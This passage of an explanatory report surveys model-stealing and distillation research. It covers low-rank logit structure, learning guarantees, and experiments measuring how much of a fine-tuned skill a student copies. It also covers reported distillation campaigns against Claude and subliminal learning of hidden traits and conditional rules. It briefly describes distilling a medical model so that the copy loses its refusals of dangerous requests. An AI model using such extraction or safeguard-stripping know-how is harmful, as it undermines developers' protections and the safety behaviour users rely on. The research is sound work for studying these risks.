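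Real language models don't satisfy the second condition, since one set of weights produces every distribution. The final layer is an obvious link between them. In the clinic's toy model, the top two scores leave a U_K of 0.45, yet an outsider who has learned the space of possible logit vectors can calculate the other three logits exactly. In Qwen3-0.6B, the hidden vector has 1,024 entries, so 20 scores aren't enough to do this, but the attacker has about a thousand unknowns instead of 150,000. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used this structure to compress full distributions without loss. This let them use more information and recover exact hidden prompts 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods. They recovered prompts, not training data, but the result shows that the structure has practical uses.

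*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a connection that extends beyond the next token. It uses a very large hypothetical table. Each row is a history, such as "Your blood test shows", and each column is a future, such as "low iron, so please", paired with a possible next token, such as "take". The entry for this example is the logit of "take" after "Your blood test shows low iron, so please", shifted so that the logits of the whole vocabulary average zero.

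If the table has low rank, a few rows determine all the others. Suppose the row for prompt C is twice the row for prompt A minus the row for prompt B. If, for a given future, "take" has a logit of 3 after A and 1 after B, it must have a logit of 5 after C. The same weights, 2 and −1, work for every other future, including those nobody has tried with C. The final layer alone doesn't imply this. It restricts the logits at each step but doesn't limit how much the effect of the same added text can differ between two prompts.

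Golowich's group tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures cut mostly from Wikipedia articles. A full table would have around ten trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They then split the table into independent directions using singular value decomposition, the method Carlini's group had used on the final layer. This time, the sizes of the directions showed no sharp drop. For OLMo-7b, the size of the i-th direction was roughly proportional to i^−0.536.

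If the exponent is above one half, a fixed number of directions approximates the table equally well however large the table gets, but below one half the number has to grow with the table. An untrained copy of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so the structure comes from training. Still, the trained model's 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the law holds exactly, the relative error is inversely proportional to the number of directions raised to the power 0.036, so halving the error takes over 200 million times as many directions. Golowich and colleagues also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. "Low rank" is therefore a loose description, and a better test is whether the structure is good enough to generate text with.

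### Writing a continuation without asking for it

Their procedure, called Lingen, continues a target prompt using the model's answers to other prompts. In the experiments, it worked as follows.

1. Collect 40,000 histories of 8 to 30 tokens each and 10,000 futures of at most about 22 tokens.
2. Find weights that make the weighted sum of the histories' rows match the target's row as closely as possible over those futures.
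3. Send each history to the model and add up the resulting logits with these weights. Apply softmax and draw a token.
4. Append that token to every history and repeat.

The test of Lingen used OLMo-1b and 50 target prompts, with five 15-token continuations drawn for each. On average, Lingen's next-token distributions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint, or of the model when given only the last five tokens. Lingen also beat a version whose weights came from next-token logits alone, without any futures. That version did well on the first token but poorly after it, so the futures help with later tokens.

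In the more surprising test, the experimenters shuffled all the tokens among the histories, and separately among the futures, so that none of them made sense or related to the target. The divergence rose but stayed below that of every alternative. One target prompt introduced a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and one continuation had it broadcasting to Tulsa, in the same state.

This procedure has a serious weakness as an attack, because the experimenters found the weights in step 2 by querying the model on the target prompt itself, followed by each of the 10,000 futures. Only the later steps avoided the target prompt, and anyone allowed to send that prompt can get the same text with a single request. Golowich's group expect that an attacker could calculate the weights on a different model, since the tables of different trained models have much in common, but they left that for later work.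 An outsider with the clinic's base model would be in a good position to try it. The procedure also needs full logits, and with 40,000 histories a 15-token continuation takes 600,000 queries.

The experiment establishes that a model's answers to one set of prompts contain information about its answers to others. A calculation that treats each position separately must therefore overstate what an attacker who sends many prompts can't know, though nobody has measured by how much.

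### A guarantee that a learner can copy the whole model

If a few rows determine the whole table, an attacker might be able to learn the entire model from a manageable number of queries. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves a similar result for models whose table of probabilities, rather than logits, has low rank. Real language models' probability tables don't have low rank, because two different prompts usually lead to almost entirely different continuations. Their rows therefore barely overlap, and one can't be calculated by combining others.

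Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved a version for logits in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. Their learner can submit any text and receive the log-probabilities of the entire vocabulary, which is far more than top-K access provides. It can also sample complete texts from the model, though it could generate these itself from the log-probabilities. The learner needs more than sampled texts because even tables of rank 2 can encode noisy parity, the problem of finding which bits of a string determine an unreliable yes-or-no label. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can solve this problem from examples alone.

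For each position in the text, the learner keeps some reference histories and a list of test futures. It expresses the text so far as a weighted sum of the reference histories and predicts the next token from the reference histories' logits. Then it checks whether the same weights also predict the model's logits further ahead. If they fail on some future, the learner adds that future to its list and starts again. Each failure reveals a direction that the list didn't cover, and a table of rank d has only about d such directions at each position, so the failures eventually stop. The learner then has a program that generates texts on its own, with a distribution close in total variation to the original model's.

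The number of queries is at most proportional to

T¹³ d⁴ V / ε⁴

apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the length of the texts, d is the rank and ε is the permitted error. Theorists call this efficient because it is a polynomial. For texts of 15 tokens, a rank of 1,000, Qwen's vocabulary and an error of 0.1, it comes to about 3 × 10³⁶. A bound like this is usually very pessimistic, but it clearly isn't an estimate of what an attack would cost.

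The theorem also requires the table to be much closer to low rank than real tables are. The average error of a rank-d approximation must be at most 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C, but in OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell as about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces the error by a factor of only 1.6. They call their result the first full learning guarantee for a class of distributions that plausibly includes modern language models, and say its assumption matches their measurements up to the exponent. But the difference in exponents is large, and it means the theorem doesn't cover the models they measured.

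A simplified version of the algorithm was run on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

Neither of these results applies directly to a server that shows only 20 scores. Most of the table would be blank, and the blanks would be in different places in each row because the visible tokens change from prompt to prompt. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who chooses prompts adaptively and exploits the shared structure might do better than their bounds suggest, but they leave open how much better.

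## Does copying the teacher's probabilities also copy its fine-tuned skill?

A rival clinic wants a model that drafts good letters, and it has little use for accurate probabilities themselves. A student model could fail to learn this skill even if it closely matched the teacher's probabilities, or learn it despite a poor match. Nie and colleagues saw both outcomes when they tried to copy their mathematics teacher model.

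### How the experiment scored a copy

The teacher was the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B whose GSM8K score had risen from 4.0% to 44.6%. Every student started as a copy of the same base model. The experimenters trained students in nine ways, using three random seeds for each, and tested them on 500 GSM8K test questions. The students generated up to 256 tokens per answer, always choosing the most likely next token, and a script checked the final number.

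Nie and colleagues compared the students on two measures. KL closure tracks distribution recovery:

KL closure = 1 − KL(T‖S) / KL(T‖C)

T is the teacher, S is the student, and C is a control student that trained on Wikipedia articles without any help from the teacher. A perfect copy scores 100%, a student no closer to the teacher than the control scores zero, and one that is further away scores below zero. PVR tracks the skill:

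PVR = (u_S − u_B) / (u_T − u_B)

Here u is the test score and B is the untouched base model. Students trained on the teacher's full logits for mathematics prompts averaged 26.9%, a gain of 22.9 points over the base model. The teacher gained 40.6 points, so the students achieved about 56% of the teacher's gain (22.9/40.6).

| Training text | What the attacker saw | KL from teacher (nats) | KL closure | GSM8K score | PVR |
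|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Nothing from the teacher | 1.037 | 0% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Wikipedia | Top-K scores, sparse method | 1.183 | −14% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Wikipedia | Top-K scores, ranking method | 0.414 | 60.0% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Wikipedia | All logits | 0.032 | 96.9% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Mathematics prompts | Top-K scores | 0.016 | 98.4% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Mathematics prompts | All logits | 0.010 | 99.0% | 26.9% | 56.5% |
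| Mathematics problems | 2,000 solutions the teacher wrote | 0.48 | – | 43.0% | 96.1% |

With full logits on Wikipedia text, the student removed 97% of the control's divergence from the teacher but regained only 15% of the skill. Switching the same training to mathematics prompts raised PVR by 41 points, and showing the student only the top K scores on those prompts lowered it by 45 points. The student that imitated the teacher's written solutions did far better than any of these, although on Wikipedia text it was 15 times further from the teacher than the full-logit student. Adding logits to the written solutions gave a PVR of 102.6%, because that student scored 45.7%, which is slightly above the teacher but well within the noise.

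KL closure is a weaker measure than it looks, because the experimenters calculated every divergence on Wikipedia text, even for the students trained on mathematics. Those students came closer to the teacher on Wikipedia than the control student, which had trained to match the teacher there. This is probably because fine-tuning the teacher on school mathematics hardly changed its predictions on Wikipedia text. A student that stayed near the base model would then score well, while the control had moved away by learning Wikipedia's style. Nie and colleagues don't report the base model's divergence from the teacher, which would confirm or rule out this explanation, but they describe the closure figures for the mathematics-trained students as sanity checks.

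The experiment shows that a close match to the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text is poor evidence that the student has copied the teacher's skill. It doesn't show that a student could match the teacher at every step of a mathematics solution and still be bad at mathematics. A student with exactly the teacher's probabilities on every possible text would write the same solutions as often as the teacher, so it would have the whole skill.

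### Why a small average divergence can hide a large loss of skill

Unless the student matches the teacher exactly, it can have a small average divergence and still solve far fewer problems that take several steps. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, and the student and teacher give the same probabilities at 92 of them. The other eight are choices of an operation or a number, and one wrong choice spoils the answer. If the teacher makes each choice correctly with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.70, the teacher solves the problem 66% of the time and the student 6% of the time. The divergence is about 0.20 nats at each of the eight choices, but averaged over all 100 tokens it is only 0.016 nats.

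The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found this kind of concentration in a real model. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at competition mathematics. In one pair, the two models' next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions. They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two distributions differed sharply. Substituting about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised the base model's score on a 2024 competition from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions was enough to eliminate the trained model's advantage. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

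That result doesn't apply directly to a company like the clinic. The same team found that supervised fine-tuning, which Nie and colleagues used to make their teacher, spread the changes over many more positions. The skill may therefore be less concentrated, although the errors still multiply.

The students trained on mathematics prompts were also limited because they saw the teacher's scores along the prompts but not along its solutions, so they had no targets for the steps where the arithmetic happens. More generally, Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a student trained on supplied text has to continue from its own words when it writes, so after one mistake it may be in a situation that its training never covered. In the worst case, the total error from small imitation mistakes grows with the square of the text's length.

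Teacher-written solutions still have this problem, because the student didn't write them, but they do contain the intermediate steps. Full logits on the prompts alone recovered as much as 56.5%, which is more surprising. The student and teacher started from the same weights, so learning to match the teacher on the prompts may also have changed how the student continued them.

### How a worse copy gained more skill

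The sparse top-K student ended up further from the teacher than the control did, but it more than doubled the control's score. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, explain the first half of this. If the training target contains only the K visible tokens, the student learns to give all the probability to them. Its probability for visible token i settles at

pᵢ = tᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ

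where the t's are the teacher's probabilities and the sum runs over the visible tokens. At the clinic, a student that sees only "iron" at 63.6% and "sodium" at 23.4% moves towards 73% and 27%, with nothing left for the other three words. KL divergence penalises this heavily, because the teacher does sometimes produce those words. But "iron" is still in first place, and the GSM8K test only ever used the most likely token.

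Nie and colleagues offer this as the reason for the improvement. In a separate set of runs with K = 20, the sparse student's top token matched the teacher's 81.0% of the time, against 75.9% for the ranking method, even though the ranking method had a much lower KL divergence. Anshumann's group got a similar result when they trained a 3-billion-parameter student on the top 12 probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student had a higher loss on ordinary text than one trained without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37), but it agreed with the teacher more often and did slightly better on standard tests. It did worse when another language model graded its free-form answers.

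Agreement on the top token probably doesn't fully explain the students' scores. The student trained with full logits on the same Wikipedia text diverged from the teacher by just 0.032 nats, and presumably agreed with its top token at least as often as the sparse student did. But it scored 10.2%, compared with the sparse student's 15.3%, and nobody has explained the difference.

Anshumann and colleagues' work also suggests that an attacker with top-K access on mathematics prompts could exceed 11.8%. Nie and colleagues trained the student behind that figure on the visible probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one, which discards what log-probabilities reveal about the hidden total. Anshumann's group kept the total by adding one artificial token to represent all the hidden ones. With 50 visible tokens, this closed 59% of the gap in loss between a student with no teacher and one with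 full probabilities, compared with 5% for the rescaled method. Their experiment was in pretraining, so the improvement might not extend to GSM8K, but an attacker would certainly try the method.

### The same test on code

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison with a teacher that they fine-tuned on MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises. Fine-tuning raised the teacher's score from 2.0% to 29.0% on 200 test problems. Each prompt included one of the problem's tests as a hint, and an answer counted as correct only if it passed the remaining tests.

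| Access | PVR, mathematics prompts | PVR, code |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K scores | 11.8% | 46.3% |
| All logits | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| Text the teacher wrote | 96.1% | 100.0% |

On code, hiding all but the top scores made no measurable difference. The 1.9-point gap in PVR corresponds to about one test problem in 200, and results varied by several points between seeds. Nie and colleagues conclude that transferring mathematical reasoning requires the teacher's written solutions, while coding skill can transfer more easily through next-token scores.

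That may be right, but two tasks are little evidence for a general rule. The code test also had no control student trained without a teacher, so some of the 45% might have come from further training of any kind. In both tests, the teacher's own text transferred almost the entire improvement. For a company deciding what to return to its customers, that matters more than the difference between the first two rows.

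### How much of the recovered skill was private?

PVR measures progress from the untouched base model, so it also counts improvements that had nothing to do with the teacher. The control was trained only on Wikipedia and still had a PVR of 8.4%. Measuring from the control's score of 7.4%, rather than the base model's 4.0%, lowers the result for top-K scores on mathematics prompts from 11.8% to about 4%. The full-logit result becomes 52% and the result for written solutions 96%, so those two findings still hold.

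The 4% is hard to tell from zero. It comes from a difference of 1.4 percentage points, or seven questions out of 500, and one of the three top-K students scored below the control's average. (The control isn't a perfect comparison either. A better one would have trained on the mathematics prompts without the teacher's scores.)

The best attacks also assumed that the attacker had suitable prompts. In the code test, the student that learned from the teacher's text used all 374 problems in the teacher's training set. An attacker in the same position at the clinic would have the lab results behind all 8,000 letters. A rival clinic could invent realistic lab results, so the assumption is reasonable for that attacker. It is much less reasonable if outsiders don't know what the company fine-tuned its model to do. The full-logit attacker's result fell from 56.5% to 15.3% when it used Wikipedia text,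 which gives some idea of how much bad prompts weaken an attack.

A bigger problem is that the skill wasn't private. GSM8K is public, so anyone could have trained the base model on it directly and obtained something very like the teacher. Even that training may have been unnecessary. The developers' *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists scores for Qwen3-0.6B-Base of 59.6% on GSM8K and 36.6% on MBPP, both higher than the fine-tuned teachers' scores.

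The two sets of tests probably used different prompts and answer formats, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a jump from 4% to 60% on the same questions suggests that the base model could already do much of this mathematics and that the experimenters' test didn't show it. Fine-tuning may have mainly taught the model to write its working in the expected form and end with a number the script could find. The control's score supports this explanation, since it nearly doubled after training on encyclopedia articles. If so, the 2,000 written solutions only had to teach a format, which is easier than teaching arithmetic.

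A high PVR therefore doesn't show that the student learned anything from the private data. The experimenters could have tested this by training another student on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K itself or from an unrelated open model. If that student had also scored 43%, an attacker would have gained nothing by querying the private teacher.

If the clinic paid doctors to write 8,000 good letters and a competitor can get equally good drafts by sending 2,000 queries, the clinic has still lost something commercially valuable.

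### Copying harder skills from text

Imitating written answers worked almost perfectly on school mathematics, but it can fail badly on harder material. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer skill at competition mathematics from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 4-billion-parameter one. Averaged over four competitions, the student scored 15.6% before training and the teacher scored 56.5%. They report the share of this gap that each method closed, which is calculated the same way as PVR.

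| Method | What the attacker sees | Average score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3% | 4% |
| Match the teacher's logits on the student's own answers | Logits | 32.8% | 42% |
| Learn from checklists | Text | 45.9% | 74% |

In the checklist method, the teacher writes four answers to each problem and the student writes eight. The teacher then compares the two sets and lists 4 to 12 criteria, such as whether a solution factorises an expression correctly. It scores each of the student's answers against this list, and reinforcement learning trains the student to score higher. An attacker needs only the teacher's text output, but must make a great many queries.

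Text beat logits even though logits contain more information about the teacher. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected the student's answers to one competition and checked whether the teacher's probabilities could pick out the correct ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, the teacher assigned the correct one a higher likelihood only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The checklist marks ranked the correct one higher 90% of the time. Hong and colleagues explain that the teacher's probabilities favour fluent reasoning in the teacher's own style, even when it is wrong. A student that learns to match those probabilities is partly learning the style.

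The method also worked with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a commercial model that returned only text. The same 4-billion-parameter student rose from 24.2% to 65.0% on a 2024 competition. But these teachers were general models, and their advantage didn't come from private fine-tuning. The student was also much smaller than the open teacher, which may partly explain why plain imitation did so much worse than in Nie and colleagues' experiment.

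*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six text-only attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with 1,000 queries. The student that sounded most like the teacher did not score highest on tests. An attack called Model Leeching, which keeps only the answers it can extract from the teacher's replies, averaged 61.05%, almost level with the best attack at 61.12%. Its free-form text resembled the teacher's far less, with a similarity score of 0.07 against 0.34. More queries didn't reliably help, and Model Leeching's accuracy fell sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The comparison ranks the attacks, but it doesn't list the student's score before training, so it can't show how much skill any of them transferred.

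An attacker may also want to copy only part of the teacher's behavior. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) considers an attacker who trains a copy of a medical model only on its successful answers. The copy is expected to pick up the teacher's medical knowledge and fluency but not its habit of refusing dangerous requests. A PVR based on ordinary medical questions would not detect that difference.

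### Distillation outside the laboratory

Companies have reported distillation from far more generated text than 2,000 solutions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and more than 23 million over the same months to Moonshot. It attributes over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The campaigns mainly targeted Claude's written reasoning, programming and ability to carry out long tasks with software tools.

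The US government has made similar accusations. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

These documents are good evidence that well-funded developers consider text worth collecting, but weaker evidence of how much skill it transfers, because they report the number of exchanges and don't compare the resulting models with versions trained without that text. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

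The campaigns are also not evidence that attackers prefer text to scores. Anthropic's service returned no token scores when Li and Wang's group checked it in 2025, so anyone copying Claude probably had to work from text. This matters for the clinic because hiding the scores would not have stopped these campaigns.

The campaigns targeted general abilities, and Anthropic doesn't report that anyone recovered its training data. It does say that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude to generate training material, and that some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data.

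## Can a student learn a private skill from outputs unrelated to it?

Training a student on the mathematics teacher's logits for Wikipedia text recovered little of the teacher's skill, but other experiments show that a student can learn something of a skill from outputs unrelated to it. A company therefore may not be able to protect a skill just by refusing questions about it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They used a system prompt, the instructions an operator places ahead of the user's text, to tell a model that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers. They trained a second copy of the model on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt, and it became substantially more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

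Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats. Qwen2.5-7B named the cat 3.1% of the time before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary copy of itself, and 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving copy.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and with teachers they had fine-tuned rather than prompted. Neither they nor the language models they used to inspect the data could reliably find the trait in it. The effect largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, which suggests that the numbers contain patterns specific to that model.

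Researchers have reproduced the effect in a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, where it is easier to follow. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to read digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher, but it is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports 100 runs of this experiment with three auxiliary outputs. The students read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Li and colleagues' version, a student reached 75% when it started from the teacher's initial weights and 9.5% when it started from different ones.

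### Why matching one output changes another

The digit outputs and the auxiliary outputs depend on the same earlier layers. Learning to read digits changed those layers, so it also changed the auxiliary outputs. A student that copies the auxiliary outputs has to change the same layers.

Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and let training move the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Put all the output numbers that the attacker queries into one long list. The Jacobian, J, is a table that gives the rate at which each of these outputs changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. Suppose the student minimises half the squared difference. Its first training step, with learning rate η, then moves its weights by

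η JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a square, so the step never points away from Δ. It is perpendicular to Δ only if Δ leaves the queried outputs unchanged. Training on probabilities with KL divergence adds a weighting between Jᵀ and J but leads to the same conclusion.

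The argument extends to the skill itself. Suppose the teacher was produced by one small training step on the private data, so that Δ = −α∇L, where L is the loss on that data, ∇L is its gradient and α is the teacher's learning rate. The student's step then changes L by about −(η/α)‖JΔ‖², so the student's loss on the clinic's letters would fall, or at worst stay the same, even if the attacker had asked only for number sequences. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for a single, sufficiently small step.

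### How much of the change comes through

A student can match its teacher's output without learning every weight change. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's three weights by 3, 1 and 2, and the attacker can query only the sum of the first two, which rises by 4. J is (1, 1, 0), so JᵀJΔ is (4, 4, 0), and a step of half that size makes the student's output match the teacher's exactly. The student's weights have now risen by 2, 2 and 0. They are closer to the teacher's than before, but the output doesn't reveal that the teacher's first weight changed more than its second, or that its third changed at all. Repeating the query would add no information, but a query that depends on the third weight would reveal its change.

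The digit network has a similar limit. Each auxiliary output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden layer, so a student with one auxiliary output learns about only one combination of them, however many noise images it sees. In matrix terms, the rank of the link between the two sets of outputs can't exceed the number of auxiliary outputs. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply as they added auxiliary outputs, then levelled off between five and ten. Even without this bottleneck, the student reached only about 83% accuracy.

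A language model has far more possible tokens than entries in its hidden vector, so its full logits can reveal the whole vector for the text an attacker queries. But that text may barely involve the parts of the model that fine-tuning changed, so Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the outputs lose nothing. In their own cat experiment, the student named the cat 90.8% of the time after training on number sequences, but only 34.3% after training on the teacher's answers to medical questions.

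A liking for cats is also a very simple change. When Li and colleagues trained students to match only two to five randomly chosen entries of the teacher's 3,584-entry hidden vector, the students still named the cat 50% to 63% of the time. A skill could easily need much more information.

The theorem is also limited because real training takes thousands of steps, and a step that doesn't point away from the teacher can still be nearly perpendicular to the teacher's direction. Kitkana and Arora measured how closely the student's steps in the digit network aligned with the direction that improved digit reading. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the alignment averaged only 0.0075, though it was positive 78% of the time. When they removed that small component, accuracy fell to 10%, yet the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well. So this slight alignment,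 repeated over many steps, accounted for nearly all the skill. The experiment also shows that a student can match everything an attacker sees and still not learn to read digits.

### How a preference gets into a list of numbers

The theorem doesn't directly cover the original owl experiment, because the teacher differed from the student only in its prompt. Their weights were the same, so Δ was zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt works much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Training on the teacher's number sequences gives the student a similar vector.

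Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. A single vector also explained most of the effect when the teacher was fine-tuned instead of prompted.

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* looks for an explanation in the tokens instead. Making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated tokens, such as "087", more likely, and the difference adds up over some 30,000 sampled numbers. This is probably only part of the explanation since, as Blank and colleagues point out, later work still found transfer in students trained without such linked tokens. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared, and the transfer got stronger. That suggests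 transfer depends more on accidental connections in the weights than on meaning.

The effect depends on how the student is trained. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can have. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when training could change all the student's weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by tuning the learning rate separately for each rank, and found that transfer weakens as the rank rises. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the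 time, while a student with no rank limit did so 3% of the time. Students with no rank limit can also acquire the preference, but they need far more data.

Whether a student shows a learned preference can also depend on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one student under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. With the same prompt, the student named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time. Without any system prompt, it did so 13.0% of the time, not much above the 8.9% before training.

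An attacker can choose the student's rank, learning rate and prompt, which makes this fragility less of an obstacle. But Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate by checking which student showed the preference most strongly, and an attacker who doesn't know what the teacher learned can't run that check.

### A skill that existed nowhere else

The base model had already learned about owls and cats in pretraining, and further training only made it favour them. A company's private skill might be something the base model can't do at all. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with an invented skill that no pretraining data could have contained.

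They created a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs. They scored the fine-tuned model, the teacher, by R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's answers account for. Always giving the average answer scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The teacher scored 0.92 on 3,000 new inputs. Before fine-tuning, only three of the model's 3,000 replies consisted of four whole numbers.

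The teacher then generated 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions. The experimenters discarded any text containing digits or words from the task. At each position, they recorded the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens, removed those with digits or number words, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on these probabilities for 20 passes.

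The student scored 0.38. An otherwise identical student trained on the text alone scored 0.00. It learned the format of the answers, giving four whole numbers every time, but not the mapping. The best linear formula for each output scored 0.27, so the first student had apparently learned some of the network's nonlinear behavior as well as its linear trend.

That was the best of three attempts, each with a different random network. The other two students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas for their networks, but those formulas came from the 50,000 private examples, which the students never saw. A score of 0.21 on an arbitrary function is clear evidence that private information reached the students. The evidence that they learn more than a rough linear trend is weaker, although all three beat the formula on the one output where it worked worst.

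Dubiński and colleagues also tested the steering-vector explanation with this mapping. They used the private examples to find the best single vector to add at one layer of the base model. With this vector, the base model scored 0.39, about the same as the student. They then added one half to every input, which produced values that had not been used to fit the vector or train the student. The score with the vector fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. So the student had learned something more general than that vector could reproduce.

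This attacker needs the teacher's probabilities at every step of its own writing, and the 32 it uses per step exceed the 20 that OpenAI's interface offers. Offering a shorter list might not protect the company much, though. In tests on a small model, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences transferred at every list length tried, and that for each preference some shorter list worked better than the full output. However, nobody has reported the same test for the arbitrary mapping.

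### Letter counting and a hidden rule

Dubiński and colleagues found that ordinary text was enough to transfer part of a skill that the base model already had in a weak form. The task was to count how often a letter appears in a list of 11 to 13 words. The base model was right 27.3% of the time, and the fine-tuned teacher was right 97.6% of the time. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6%. When they limited LoRA to the attention layers in both the teacher and the student, the student reached 59.8%.

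The experimenters also taught a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name and in English otherwise. It answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with women's names. The teacher then continued number sequences, and the experimenters kept about 90,000 that were especially characteristic of it compared with the base model. Three students trained on the teacher's top-32 probabilities for these sequences, restricted to number tokens and separators. They answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with women's names (range 15.0% to 38.8%) and on none of the others.

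Sampled text also worked here, but it took 50 times as many sequences (4.5 million) and a different teacher that followed the rule because of a steering vector. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. It reached 17.0% at one point and finished at 8.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues don't report PVR, but it can be calculated from their figures if we assume the base model scores zero on the mapping and the French rule.

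| Skill | What the student saw | Student | Teacher | PVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary mapping, best of three | Top-32 probabilities | 0.38 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Arbitrary mapping, worst of three | Top-32 probabilities | 0.21 | 0.93 | 23% |
| Arbitrary mapping | Text | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Letter counting, all layers | Text | 44.1% | 97.6% | 24% |
| Letter counting, attention layers only | Text | 59.8% | 95.2% | 48% |
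| French after a woman's name | Top-32 probabilities | 23.5% | 95.5% | 25% |

When an attacker can ask for the skill directly, doing so is far more efficient, as the 96% PVR from the mathematics teacher's written solutions shows.

A student can also learn mathematics from number sequences, at least to some extent. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, fine-tuned a teacher on GSM8K and trained students only on number sequences that it wrote. The students' scores on GSM8K and on a harder test rose with the number of sequences. In control experiments, students improved much less when their teachers had been trained on solutions with random numbers in them or on solutions to the wrong problems. Dong and colleagues warn against attributing all of the gain to reasoning ability, because some of it may come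 from the format of the answers.

### Why a skill is not a record

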